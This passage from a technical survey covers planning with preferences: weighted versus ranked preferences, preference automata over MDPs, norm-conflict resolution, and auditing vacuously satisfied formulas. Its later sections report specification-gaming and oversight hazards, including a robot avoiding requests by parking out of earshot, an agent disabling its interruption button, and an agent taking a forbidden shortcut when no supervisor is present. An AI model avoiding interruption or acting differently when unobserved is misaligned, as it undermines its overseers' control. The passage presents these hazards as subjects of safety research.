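Under lex(*food*, *waiting*), the restaurant is best and pizza comes third. Under the sum, pizza is best, and crêpes tie with the restaurant. LPP also has a rule called leximin, which starts with each plan's best-satisfied preference and puts crêpes last. The economics rule of the same name starts with the worst-off instead and would put crêpes second.

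The values don't have to be numbers. A user can choose from a scale such as "best", "good", "indifferent", "bad" and "worst", although adding these values then requires a rule. Bienvenu and colleagues believe that such values are much easier to obtain from people than numerical ones, but they had not run a usability study of the language. Users still have to compare unlike things, except with lex. The operator & compares the weight for *food* with the weight for *waiting*, so a "bad" meal has to be about as bad as a "bad" wait.

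### The same preferences, weighted and ranked

The two approaches can disagree about the same plans. Suppose the office robot must deliver the coffee, and the designer has three preferences:

- p1, with weight 5: the vase stays whole;
- p2, with weight 3: the delivery takes at most two minutes;
- p3, with weight 3: the robot stays out of the meeting room.

Only two plans are possible. Plan X takes the corridor and breaks the vase. Plan Y goes through the meeting room and arrives late.

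| Plan | Violates | Weighted cost | Strict ranking, p1 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | p1 | 5 | worse |
| Y | p2, p3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | better |

A planner that minimises the weighted cost picks X and breaks the vase. A planner that uses lex(p1, p2, p3) picks Y because Y satisfies p1 and X does not, so p2 and p3 do not affect the choice.

Neither answer is wrong in itself. Under the weights, p1 is the most important preference, but p2 and p3 together outweigh it. Under the ranking, no number of lesser preferences can outweigh p1, so the planner would violate even 50 of them to save the vase.

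A designer can reproduce a strict ranking with weights if each weight is greater than the sum of the weights below it. For three preferences, the weights 4, 2 and 1 work. For 20 preferences, doubling the weight each time makes the largest 524,288. LPP can also express the weighted metric by assigning each violation a value, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, and adding the values. The disagreement over X and Y therefore comes from the rule for combining preferences, and a designer can use either rule in LPP.

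Costs without an upper limit are harder. Gerevini and Long concede that if a preference C is to take priority over time or fuel, its weight has to exceed any possible consumption, which the designer may be unable to determine. For time, they suggest minimising

is-violated(C) + 1 − 1/T,

where T is the duration of the plan. They state that this always favours a plan that satisfies C, but it does so only if T is at least 1. Measured in hours, a half-hour plan that violates C costs 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, while a two-hour plan that satisfies C costs 0.5, so the planner violates C. Measuring T in minutes solves the problem for these two plans.

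### How planners search

PPLAN, the planner that Bienvenu and colleagues built for LPP, constructs plans one action at a time. After each action, it rewrites every basic desire into what the rest of the plan still has to satisfy, as in the construction of the automaton for φ. This step, called progression, happens during the search and only for the partial plans PPLAN reaches.

A planner can discard a partial plan as soon as it breaks a hard requirement, but not when it violates a preference, because every other plan may turn out to be worse. PPLAN therefore uses best-first search. It gives each partial plan an optimistic weight, which assumes that every preference the plan has not yet ruled out will be satisfied, and always extends the plan with the lowest weight. Adding actions can never lower this weight, so when a finished plan has the lowest weight, no partial plan can lead to a better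 one. The user has to set a maximum plan length, because otherwise the search might forever extend a plan that never satisfies its last preference but never rules it out either. The result is optimal among plans up to that length.

Bienvenu and colleagues tested PPLAN on 60 versions of the dinner problem and counted how many partial plans it had to extend. They compared it with breadth-first and depth-first search, and gave both the best achievable weight in advance so that they could stop on reaching it. In 55 of the 60 tests, PPLAN extended no more partial plans than either of them, and usually far fewer. In one typical test it extended 29, compared with 1,975 for breadth-first search and 1,113 for depth-first search. In most of the exceptions, the best available plan was short but not ideal. PPLAN found it quickly but then had to prove that nothing better existed.

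The problems were small, and most of the best plans had six actions or fewer, but one test still took 51,753 extensions. Simple hard rules, such as never driving twice in a row, reduced this to 8,157.

The optimistic weight gives little guidance on "eventually" preferences. A partial plan can never rule out F coffee, so a robot about to pick up the coffee scores no better than one driving away from the machine. Compilation addresses this by turning temporal preferences into a form an ordinary planner can use. HPlan-P, by Baier and colleagues, translates each preference into an automaton and adds the automaton's state to the description of the world, as in a product MDP. F coffee then becomes a preference that the automaton be in an accepting state at the end of the plan, and standard planning heuristics can estimate how many actions that will take. Bienvenu and colleagues report that when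 Baier and McIlraith applied the idea to LPP preferences, the resulting planner in some cases extended about a tenth as many partial plans as PPLAN.

HPlan-P searches by branch and bound. It finds a plan, discards partial plans that cannot beat that plan's cost, and repeats this with each better plan it finds. The first plans it returns may be poor, and it can guarantee the best one only if it completes the search.

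A further compilation removes preferences altogether by adding two artificial actions for each one. At the end of the plan, the planner must take one of the two. The first has zero cost but is possible only if the preference is satisfied, while the second is always possible and has a cost equal to the preference's weight. Any planner that minimises action costs can solve the resulting problem. In the example above, giving up p1 would add 5 to the plan's cost, and giving up p2 and p3 would add 6.

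In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the designer reduces the search by supplying recipes for breaking a task into smaller ones, such as "fetch coffee" into driving to the machine, picking up a cup and driving back. *HTN Planning with Preferences* (Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith) extends PDDL3 so that users can also state preferences about how the planner breaks tasks down. Its planner, HTNPlan-P, builds on an existing HTN planner, SHOP2, and uses branch and bound with heuristics that use the hierarchy to measure progress towards satisfying the preferences. *On Planning with Preferences in HTN* (Sohrabi and McIlraith, 2009) describes a separate planner, HTNPLAN, which takes qualitative preferences in an extension of LPP and is provably optimal.

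Sohrabi and colleagues compared HTNPlan-P with HPlan-P and SGPlan5, the top performers in the preference tracks of the 2006 competition. HTNPlan-P's plans were at least as good as theirs in all but a few cases. Its recipes give it knowledge that the other two planners don't have, but they also rule out any good plan that the designer didn't think of.

### Preferences that a plan meets by avoiding them

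A plan can satisfy a conditional preference by making sure that its condition never comes true. Gerevini and Long give the rule that a used taxi at the depot must be cleaned:

sometime-after (at depot ∧ used) clean.

A taxi that doesn't return to the depot need not be cleaned. If cleaning takes time and the metric penalizes time, the best-scoring plan may be to leave the dirty taxi in the street.

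A designer might try to prevent this by adding a preference that taxis return. Suppose the penalty is 10 for cleaning a taxi, 15 for leaving it dirty at the depot and 8 for not returning it, and the plans are otherwise equal. Not returning has the lowest total penalty, so the planner still leaves the taxi in the street. If the penalty for not returning were above 10, or returning were a hard requirement, the planner would return the taxi and clean it.

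LPP's conditional preferences have the same weakness, because a plan gets the best possible weight, 0, whenever the condition is false. This can matter when the agent's actions affect the condition. In Claire's example, *can cook* refers to the ingredients she has at the start, which no plan can change. But she can satisfy the preference "if Claire cooks, she washes up afterwards" by ordering pizza instead. That may be acceptable for dinner, but it is less acceptable for a robot that should answer every request for coffee within two minutes. If *request* is true only when the robot hears one, the robot can satisfy this rule by parking in the basement, where it hears none.

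The loophole is harder to see in Son and Pontelli's language, which has a shorthand for preferring one action to another. "Taxi rather than drive" means that if both actions are possible, the traveller takes the taxi and does not drive. But in their travel example, a taxi is available only after somebody has called one, so a traveller who never calls a taxi and drives to the airport satisfies the preference. A designer can look for such cases by checking how often the "if" condition was true, which a later section explains how to measure.

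Counting violations can lead to a related form of avoidance. Bienvenu and colleagues consider a cook who wants every ingredient to be fresh. PDDL3 can count the ingredients that are not fresh, but it can't divide that count by the total. A meal of two frozen ingredients therefore scores better than one with ten fresh ingredients and three frozen ones, so the planner can improve its score by using fewer ingredients.

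### Weights as a place for error

A weighted metric reintroduces the rate of exchange between vases and deliveries that φ avoided, along with some of the problems of hand-written rewards. The designer often chooses the weights just to get the planner running, but the planner applies every ratio between them, whether or not the designer considered it.

Units are the simplest example. Suppose somebody changes the coffee-break problem to measure time in days instead of hours, but keeps every preference's formula and all the weights the same. The value to be minimized is now about 7.8 for the four-hour plan, 5.3 for the six-hour plan and 1.7 for the eight-hour plan, which reverses their original order.

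Default weights can cause similar problems. PDDL3 gives every unnamed preference a weight of 1. If the designer adds "the vase stays whole" as an unnamed preference to a metric that counts seconds, breaking the vase counts the same as one extra second, so the planner will break it to save two seconds.

Asking the designer to choose between pairs of plans that satisfy different preferences is a better way to find these errors than checking the formulas, since each formula may express exactly what the designer meant. A designer who chooses plan Y over plan X learns that the weight of p1 must be greater than 6. The most useful pairs are those whose order changes with a small change in the weights, and a program can search for them. If the designer keeps rejecting the planner's choice however high the weight of p1 is, a strict ranking is probably closer to what the designer wants.

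## Planning with preferences when outcomes are uncertain

Each plan in the previous section produces exactly one trace, so a ranking of traces is also a ranking of plans. In an MDP, a policy can produce many traces, each with its own probability. To choose a policy, the designer therefore needs to rank probability distributions over traces as well as individual traces.

Weighted preferences extend easily to uncertain outcomes, because a program can minimise the expected penalty. The weights also determine how much risk the robot accepts. Strict rankings lead to extreme behaviour. If the robot must maximise the probability of keeping the vase whole before it considers anything else, it will stay on its charger forever to avoid a one-in-a-million risk to the vase.

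Designers may also be unable to compare some outcomes. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) gives two reasons. An agent may have to act before it knows all of the user's preferences, for instance because it has lost contact with a server, or two outcomes may have no common measure.

### Three policies and two colleagues

Suppose Ann and Ben have both asked for coffee, and the office robot's battery lasts for one delivery. In outcome *a* Ann gets her coffee, in *b* Ben gets his, and in *c* nobody does. The manager prefers both *a* and *b* to *c* but cannot compare *a* with *b*. The robot has three policies:

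| Policy | *a* (Ann) | *b* (Ben) | *c* (nobody) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| π₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| π₃ | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

π₁ dominates π₂, because it serves Ben equally often and Ann more often. The manager's preferences do not rank π₁ against π₃, since π₁ is better for Ann and π₃ is better for Ben. They do not rank π₂ against π₃ either, although π₂ leaves both colleagues without coffee three times as often.

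A manager who finds this last result absurd probably considers *a* and *b* equally good, which is different from being unable to compare them. If they are equally good, only the chance that somebody gets coffee matters. That chance is 0.8 for π₁, 0.7 for π₂ and 0.9 for π₃, so π₃ is the best policy. A designer who asks about preferences and records "no preference" both for equally good outcomes and for outcomes that can't be compared loses this distinction.

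### The preference automaton

Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, start from a finite list of LTLf formulas and a partial order on them, which may leave some pairs unranked. Every trace has to satisfy at least one formula, so the designer may need to add one for "none of these". A program then builds a preference automaton in four steps:

1. It builds an ordinary automaton for each formula.
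2. It runs these automata side by side, so that one combined state records the state of each.
3. For each combined state, it lists the formulas that a run ending there satisfies and deletes any formula for which the list contains a better one.
4. It groups the combined states that have the same remaining formulas, and draws arrows from worse groups to better ones.

The graph in step 4 can sort runs into any number of grades, whereas an ordinary automaton only accepts or rejects them. The graph can also leave two groups unconnected. Step 3 allows formulas to overlap. If visiting A and B is better than visiting A, a run that visits both satisfies both formulas but counts only as the better outcome.

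The rule for drawing arrows can have the unintended effect of making the robot serve only one colleague when it could serve both. Under this rule, one run is at least as good as another if each of its remaining formulas is at least as good as some remaining formula of the other run. Suppose a larger battery lets the robot serve both colleagues, and the designer has listed F ann, F ben and "neither". A run that serves both keeps F ann and F ben, while a run that serves only Ann keeps only F ann. The run for Ann alone is at least as good as the run for both, because F ann is at least as good as itself. The reverse does not hold, because F ben is not at least as good as F ann, so the rule ranks serving only Ann above serving both.

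The designer can prevent this by adding F ann ∧ F ben to the list and ranking it first. The formulas in Rahmani and colleagues' experiment exclude one another, so the problem does not arise there.

The program then forms the product of the preference automaton and the MDP, as it would for a single formula. The method assumes that every run ends. Each final pair of states belongs to one of the groups, so a policy determines the probability of ending in each group.

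### Three ways to order distributions

To compare these probabilities, Rahmani and colleagues use three stochastic orders that Massey described in 1987. For an outcome x, let x↑ be the set of outcomes at least as good as x, and x↓ the set of outcomes that are x or worse. A set is increasing if, for every outcome it contains, it also contains all better ones. Each order has its own family of sets:

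- the strong order uses all increasing sets;
- the weak order uses the set x↑ for each outcome x;
- the weak* order uses, for each outcome x, the set of all outcomes outside x↓.

One policy dominates another if it is at least as likely to end in each set of the family and more likely to end in some particular set. The families also contain the empty set and the set of all outcomes, but these don't affect the comparison because every policy ends in the first with probability 0 and in the second with probability 1.

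In the coffee example, the weak order uses {*a*} and {*b*}, and the other two orders also use {*a*, *b*}. The probability of {*a*, *b*} is the sum of the probabilities of {*a*} and {*b*}, so all three orders agree. They can disagree when there are four outcomes. In an example from Rahmani and colleagues, *a* is best, *d* is worst, and *b* and *c* lie between them and are incomparable. Policy P gives *b*, *c* and *d* with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Policy Q gives *a*, *b* and *d* with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

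| Set | Orders that use it | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*} | strong, weak | 0 | 0.3 |
| {*a*, *b*} | all three | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {*a*, *c*} | all three | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | strong, weak* | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Q dominates P under the weak order, P dominates Q under the weak* order, and neither dominates the other under the strong order. The weak order reflects the chance of the best outcome but ignores the chance of avoiding the worst. The weak* order does the opposite. A designer who picks one of them is therefore making a decision about risk.

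The strong order avoids this decision. It ranks one policy at least as high as another exactly when the first policy's expected value is at least as high under every assignment of numbers to outcomes that respects the user's preferences. But it leaves more policies unranked than the weak order does, and it can require checking far more sets. For ten mutually incomparable outcomes, the weak order requires checking 10 sets and the strong order requires checking 1,022.

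### Objectives and the return of weights

The probability of ending in each set in the family becomes an objective to maximise. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy raises one of these probabilities without lowering another. Rahmani and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal policy is undominated under the chosen order, so existing programs for multi-objective MDPs can find the most preferred policies.

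Computing all undominated policies is generally infeasible. Rahmani and colleagues instead draw a random weight for each set, make the reward of each final state the sum of the weights of the sets that contain it, and solve the result as an ordinary MDP with one reward. Repeating this with other weights gives a sample of undominated policies.

In the coffee example, let {*a*} have weight w and {*b*} weight 1 − w. Policy π₁ scores 0.5w + 0.3(1 − w) and π₃ scores 0.2w + 0.7(1 − w), so the program picks π₁ if w is above 4/7 and π₃ if it is below. It never picks π₂ when both weights are positive. The partial order rules out π₂ without a specific value of w, but somebody still has to choose between Ann and Ben, either by setting w or by picking from a list of policies.

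### The garden experiment

The case study is about a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its battery lasts 12 steps. A bird roams through part of the garden, and the bee has to hide whenever the two are in the same cell. The bee also cannot pollinate in the rain. The owner, Bob, distinguishes four outcomes:

- p₁: tulips first, then at least one other kind;
- p₂: two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids;
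- p₃: only tulips;
- p₄: only daisies, only orchids or nothing.

In the preference order, p₁ is highest, p₄ is lowest, and p₂ and p₃ are incomparable. The MDP has 10,460 states, and the product has 36,649. Building both took about five seconds.

For each of the three orders, Rahmani and colleagues computed policies for 1,000 random sets of weights. No policy in a sample dominated another, which the theorem already guarantees, so this checks the program more than the idea. Here are four of the policies for the weak order, with the percentage of runs that end in each outcome:

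| Weights on {p₁}, {p₁, p₂}, {p₁, p₃} | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.742, 0.208, 0.050 | 24.0 | 19.2 | 54.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.428, 0.223, 0.349 | 23.9 | 1.1 | 74.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.134, 0.519, 0.347 | 17.3 | 46.5 | 35.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.141, 0.541, 0.318 | 6.8 | 80.6 | 11.9 | 0.7 |

Even a large weight on p₁ does not raise the probability of achieving it above about 24 percent. Reaching p₁ takes at least 12 steps, which uses the whole battery, so a single delay rules it out. A failed attempt often ends in p₃, because the bee has already pollinated the tulips when it runs out of time. In Rahmani and colleagues' earlier version of the experiment, one policy achieved p₂ in almost every run. Bob can therefore have p₂ almost for certain, or try for p₁ and often get p₃ instead.

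The result is sensitive to small changes in the weights. Between the last two rows, no weight differs by more than 0.03, but the chance of p₂ rises from 46.5 to 80.6 percent. Bob has no basis for choosing between these two sets of weights, so he would do better to choose a row by its outcome percentages.

Equal weights are not neutral either. Since p₁ belongs to every set and p₂ and p₃ only to some, equal weights imply a value for each outcome, and this value depends on the order. In a second scenario, the bee reaches the cell it aims for with a probability of only 0.7. The next table gives the results for equal weights, along with the implied value of p₂ and p₃ if p₁ is worth 1 and p₄ is worth 0:

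| Order | Value of p₂ and of p₃ | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1/3 | 0.8 | 82.1 | 12.0 | 5.1 |
| Strong | 1/2 | 0.2 | 93.1 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Weak* | 2/3 | 0.0 | 95.3 | 0.7 | 4.0 |

With reliable movement, all three orders led to p₁ in 24.1 percent of runs and p₃ in 69.9 percent. When movement is unreliable, p₁ becomes nearly unattainable and the bee settles for p₂. In every row, p₂ and p₃ have the same value, so the program treats them as equally good, although Bob said only that he could not compare them.

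### Other methods

Other planning methods ask the user for different information, and most of them cannot represent incomparable goals.

| Method | What the user supplies | What happens to incomparable goals |
|---|---|---|
| Preference automaton | Formulas, a partial order and a stochastic order, then weights or a choice of policy | Some policies remain unranked |
| Opportunistic planning | Formulas and a partial order | Replacing one with the other does not count as an improvement |
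| Prioritised choice logic | A formula that lists alternatives from best to worst | The user has to rank them or treat them as equal |
| Minimum-violation planning | Rules with priorities | The user has to rank them |
| Norm-conflict resolution | Formulas with numerical weights | The weights determine a trade-off |

**Opportunistic planning.** In *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, Kulkarni and Fu (2022) consider only whether a robot can achieve a goal with certainty. A program works out which goals the robot can guarantee from each state. A move is an improvement if it leads to a state where the robot can guarantee a better goal. A "safe and almost-surely improving" strategy makes an improvement with probability 1, and a "safe and positively improving" strategy makes one with probability above zero. Under either strategy,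 the robot never risks moving to a state with a worse guarantee.

In one example, a cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid prefers visiting either B or E to visiting A, but has no ranking between B and E. With four units of battery, it cannot guarantee a visit to B or guarantee a visit to E from its starting cell, but moving west is certain to take it to a cell from which it can guarantee one of the two. With two units, moving west might take it to such a cell but is not certain to, so the robot has a positively improving strategy but not an almost-surely improving one.

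The program requires only a list of which transitions are possible, which helps when nobody can estimate their probabilities. But it treats a one-in-a-million chance of improvement the same as a 90 percent chance. It cannot distinguish π₁ from π₂ in the coffee example, since all three outcomes are possible under both policies. The robot will also never give up a guaranteed goal for a 99.9 percent chance of a better one if failure would leave it with a worse guarantee. The goals must be ones that a finite run can fulfil permanently, which excludes "never break the vase".

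*Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) defines a prioritised choice logic by adding two operators to LTLf. Ordered disjunction means "A if possible, otherwise B". Prioritised conjunction requires both of two preferences and gives priority to the first. If a formula lists n alternatives, a run that achieves the k-th best has a dissatisfaction score of k/(n + 1), and a run that achieves none has a score of 1. A program minimises the expected score by combining the MDP with an automaton that assigns the appropriate weight at the end of the run.

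The formula implies numerical scores that the user never wrote, and these can make how much risk the robot accepts depend on an alternative that never occurs. Suppose the formula is "hot coffee, otherwise cold coffee". A shortcut gives hot coffee with probability 0.6 and a spilled cup otherwise, while the safe route always gives cold coffee. The shortcut scores 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6 and the safe route 2/3, so the robot takes the shortcut, which has the lower score. If the designer adds "otherwise tea" at the end, although the office has no tea, the scores become 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55 and 2/4 = 0.5, and the robot takes the safe route.

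Li and colleagues tested the language on an eight-by-eight grid where the robot often slips. From most cells, the robot was more likely to reach b with the formula "visit b, otherwise a or c" than with a plain "or" between all three. In another test, a formula joined two preferences by prioritised conjunction, and an added hole made the lower-priority one impossible to satisfy from the upper left corner. Every policy starting there then got the worst possible score, so the robot had no reason to pursue the higher-priority preference. φ has the same problem when the vase is already broken.

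The score ranks every pair of runs, so the language cannot express incomparability. Li and colleagues left out negation of preferences because denying "a flight, otherwise a train" could mean that the two are equally good, that they are incomparable, or that the train is better.

**Minimum-violation planning** methods decide which low-priority rules a plan should break when it cannot keep them all. Tumova and colleagues applied the idea to safety rules in 2013. The methods that Rahmani and colleagues survey assume that every action has a known outcome, so they do not apply directly to an MDP, where even a deterministic policy produces a distribution over violations. Kulkarni and Fu add that existing methods of this kind assume a complete ranking.

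*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) covers planning with social and moral norms written in LTL. Norms conflict when every policy has zero probability of satisfying all of them, so this probability can't be used to choose between policies. The paper replaces it with the violation cost from norm inference, a discounted count of the offending steps in a run. The user gives each norm a weight, and the program minimises the expected weighted sum of the violation costs.

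To compute this, the program lets the agent suspend any norm for one step. During that step, the norm's automaton stays in its current state, and the agent incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The program chooses actions and suspensions together in a product of the MDP and all the norms' automata.

Measuring violations by their duration makes the result depend heavily on how the designer defines a proposition. In the office formula, *vase* stays true once the vase is broken. If the vase breaks at the first step of an endless run and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100 times the norm's weight. If *vase* were true only at the moment of breaking, the penalty would equal the weight. The formula G ¬vase forbids the same accident under both definitions, but the robot will accept much longer detours to avoid it under the first. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that how bad it is to break a real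 moral norm probably does not depend mainly on duration, and believe that the method can accommodate other penalties.

In *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg (2018) tests the method on a simulated vacuum cleaner and reports that in every domain the researchers tried, the behaviour matched their intuitions about what was right. This is weak evidence, since the researchers did not compare the behaviour with the judgements of anyone outside the project.

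### Learning the weights from behaviour

Users may find it easier to show what they want than to set weights. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes a program that estimates the weights from the norms and some recorded runs by a demonstrator. The program first estimates the demonstrator's policy from the runs. It then computes a policy that strongly favours actions with a low violation cost under the current weights, and adjusts the weights step by step to make the two policies as similar as possible.

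The test used a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, with a good cell in the top left corner and a bad cell between the two. One norm, with weight w₁, requires the agent always to be in the good cell, and the other, with weight w₂, forbids the bad cell. The best route depends on the ratio w₂/w₁. Below about 1.82, the agent goes straight through the bad cell. From there up to 9.5, it goes through the centre of the grid, and between 9.5 and 14 it keeps to the far side. Above 14, it does not try to reach the good cell.

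Kasenberg and Scheutz took one demonstrator from each range and recorded ten runs of ten steps. They also gave the program two false norms, which required the opposite of the real ones.

| True w₁, w₂ | Recovered w₁, w₂ | True ratio | Recovered ratio | Same policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | 3 | 2.1 | yes |
| 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | 11.5 | 11.0 | yes |
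| 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | 15.7 | none, as w₁ = 0 | not in every cell |

In the first three cases, the program reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour but not the exact weights. It could not have recovered the weights much more accurately, because all ratios within a range produce the same behaviour on this grid. On a different grid, the ranges would have different limits, and a ratio of 0.5 could lead to a different route from a ratio of 1. In the fourth case, the program also gave a weight of 0.066 to the false norm against entering the good cell. A robot that learned this norm might avoid the good cell even where it could reach it without conflict.

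The demonstrations came from Kasenberg and Scheutz's own planning algorithm, so they matched the learning program's assumptions more consistently than people's behavior would. The running time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes the method impractical for real systems. They suggest that an agent could invent new dilemmas and ask a person to resolve them. The most informative dilemmas would be those near the limits of a range of weights, where a small difference in weights changes the best route.

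Watching behaviour cannot reveal whether a person considers two outcomes equally good or cannot compare them. A manager who has to send the only cup of coffee to Ann or Ben will send it to one of them in either case, and the program will infer a weight. The designer can distinguish the cases by asking which the manager would choose if Ben's coffee came with a biscuit. A manager who considers the original outcomes equally good should now choose Ben. If the manager still cannot choose, the outcomes are probably incomparable, and the designer should leave them unranked.

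## Auditing a policy that satisfies its formula

Whichever method produced a policy, the designer will usually check it by measuring how often its runs satisfy the formula. A high figure can hide the fault of the robot that parked in the basement to avoid hearing requests for coffee. Suppose its rule is

G(request → F grant),

where *grant* is true when the robot hands over a cup. On a trace without requests, the "if" part is false at every step, so the formula holds even if the robot cannot deliver anything. This is vacuous satisfaction, because the clause about granting played no part in it, just as the vacuum robot's cleaning goals played no part once it had blocked a door.

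### Vacuity in formal verification

The concept comes from model checking, in which a program determines whether every run of a system model satisfies a formula. If some run violates the formula, the program outputs that run. If none does, most programs report only that the formula holds. Kupferman and Vardi (2003), in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, explain that an engineer still has reason to be suspicious, because the model or the formula may contain a mistake. In 1997, Beer and colleagues had described an efficient test for a restricted class of formulas, in a paper that Purandare and Somenzi call seminal in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*. Kupferman and Vardi extended the test to more expressive specifications.

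The test replaces one part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. If the system satisfies even the stricter formula, the replaced part made no difference. For the request rule there are two such replacements:

| Replacement | Stricter formula | A system that passes |
|---|---|---|
| *grant* becomes false | G ¬request | never receives a request |
| *request* becomes true | G F grant | keeps handing out coffee whether or not anyone asks |

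If the system fails a stricter formula, the program can output a run that violates it. For G ¬request, this could be a run in which somebody requests coffee and gets it. Verification researchers call such a run an interesting witness.

Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard every vacuity found in real projects as a problem. A rule about what to do in a fire is vacuous in every run without a fire, and this is not a fault in the rule.

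Some clauses make no difference in any system. If a designer adds G(vase → F coffee) to the office formula φ, the new clause has no effect because φ already forbids breaking the vase. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* covers specifications like this, which are equivalent to simpler ones. In *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2020) found that vacuities were common in benchmark specifications and that removing them could make synthesis much faster.

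### Measuring vacuity in a learned policy

A model checker gives one verdict on all runs together, but a policy may trigger a clause in some runs and not in others. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, therefore turns vacuity into a probability. For an LTLf formula φ and a part ψ of it, the vacuity score is

V_ψ(π) = the probability that a run of π satisfies the stricter formula, given that it satisfies φ.

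The score is 0 if ψ mattered in every successful run and 1 if it mattered in none. It is undefined if the policy never satisfies φ.

Suppose the office robot makes 100 runs under the request rule. In 10 of them, it hears a request and fails to answer it. Of the 90 successful runs, 72 contain no request and so also satisfy G ¬request. The vacuity score for *grant* is 72/90, or 0.8. The robot satisfies its formula in 90 percent of runs, but it answers its requests in only 18 of the 28 runs that had any.

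Whether a vacuity score of 0.8 is high depends on what other policies could score. The environmental floor is the lowest score among policies whose satisfaction probability reaches a chosen level. If nobody asks for coffee on one day in five, even a robot that always waits within earshot and answers every request scores 0.2, so the floor is 0.2 and the remaining 0.6 is due to the robot's policy. For a small MDP, linear programming on the product MDP is one way to compute the floor exactly.

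Bacchiani's other comparison uses trained policies that perform about as well as the audited policy. Their satisfaction probabilities must be within 0.02 of the audited policy's, and their task rewards must differ from its reward by at most 5 percent of the range between the highest and lowest rewards. The matched excess is the audited policy's vacuity score minus the average score of these other policies. A positive value means that the audited policy leaves the clause untested more often than they do on average.

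The score is uninformative for a simple prohibition. In φ = F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬vase, replacing *vase* with "true" makes the whole formula false, so every policy that ever succeeds scores 0, even in a building without a vase. The same happens with *coffee* and *office*. Bacchiani flags such parts as "root-necessary" and does not treat their scores as ordinary evidence. The score is useful for clauses that a run can satisfy in more than one way, such as those containing "if" or "or".

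### Two paths across a frozen lake

FrozenLake is a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal without stepping into a hole. Bacchiani's version has two further marked cells, *act* and *reset*, and the formula

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

Two eight-move paths lead safely to the goal. The first passes through *act* and later through *reset*, while the second avoids *act*. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward. Replacing *reset* with "false" turns the last clause into G ¬act. The first path violates this stricter formula and the second satisfies it, so an agent that always takes the first has a vacuity score of 0, and one that always takes the second has a score of 1. The environmental floor is 0 because an agent can succeed and still exercise the clause every time by taking the first path.

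Bacchiani trained Q-learning agents with three rewards, using 50 random seeds for each. The task reward does not depend on the formula. The agent receives the sparse reward at the end of a run that satisfies the formula. The shaped reward adds potential-based shaping to the sparse reward.

| Reward | Mean matched excess | 95% interval | Policies that avoid *act* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
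| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The last column makes the averages easier to interpret. Bacchiani reports that 44 of the sparse-reward policies had a positive excess. The other two counts follow from the averages if each policy always takes the same path and all the policies form one comparison group. (One policy trained on the task reward did not satisfy the formula, so it has no score.)

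About half of the agents trained with the shaped reward avoided *act*. Their value is negative only because agents with the sparse reward avoided it more often, so it does not show that they usually exercised the clause. The two rewards have the same optimal policies, so the difference comes from which of these policies the agents happened to find during training. The difference was too persistent to be an accident of a few seeds, but a designer could not rely on shaping to make a robot practise its reset.

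In other environments, the choice of reward did not affect vacuity. In Taxi, where an agent picks up and drops off a passenger, every trained policy avoided the situation that triggers a maintenance clause. In one version of OfficeWorld, each order of collecting coffee and mail went unused in roughly half the policies, which is harmless because the formula allows either order.

Bacchiani attributes the Taxi result to the environment. Three rewards led to the same behaviour, but this does not rule out other successful policies. A high environmental floor would be better evidence for Bacchiani's explanation.

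### Hazards that the formula names

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces small environments in which a visible reward can differ from a hidden measure of what the designer wants. Bacchiani adapted three of them and wrote a formula for each.

In Safe Interruptibility, the agent must cross a tile that has a 50 percent chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode. It can prevent this by first stepping on a button. Leike and colleagues want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, and so leaves the button alone, but pressing it earns more reward on average. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour to the button takes 12. The goal is worth 50 points and each step costs 1, so the detour earns 38. In the original 100-step episodes, the direct route earns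 42 if the agent gets through and −100 if it is stopped, for an average of −29.

In Absent Supervisor, a supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent loses 30 points if it takes a shortcut across a particular tile while the supervisor is there. Without the supervisor, the shortcut earns 47 points and the long route 41, but the agent should take the long route in both cases. In Whisky and Gold, drinking whisky earns the agent a small bonus but makes most of its later moves random.

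The table gives the satisfaction probabilities that the trained policies reached:

| Environment and formula | Task reward only | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
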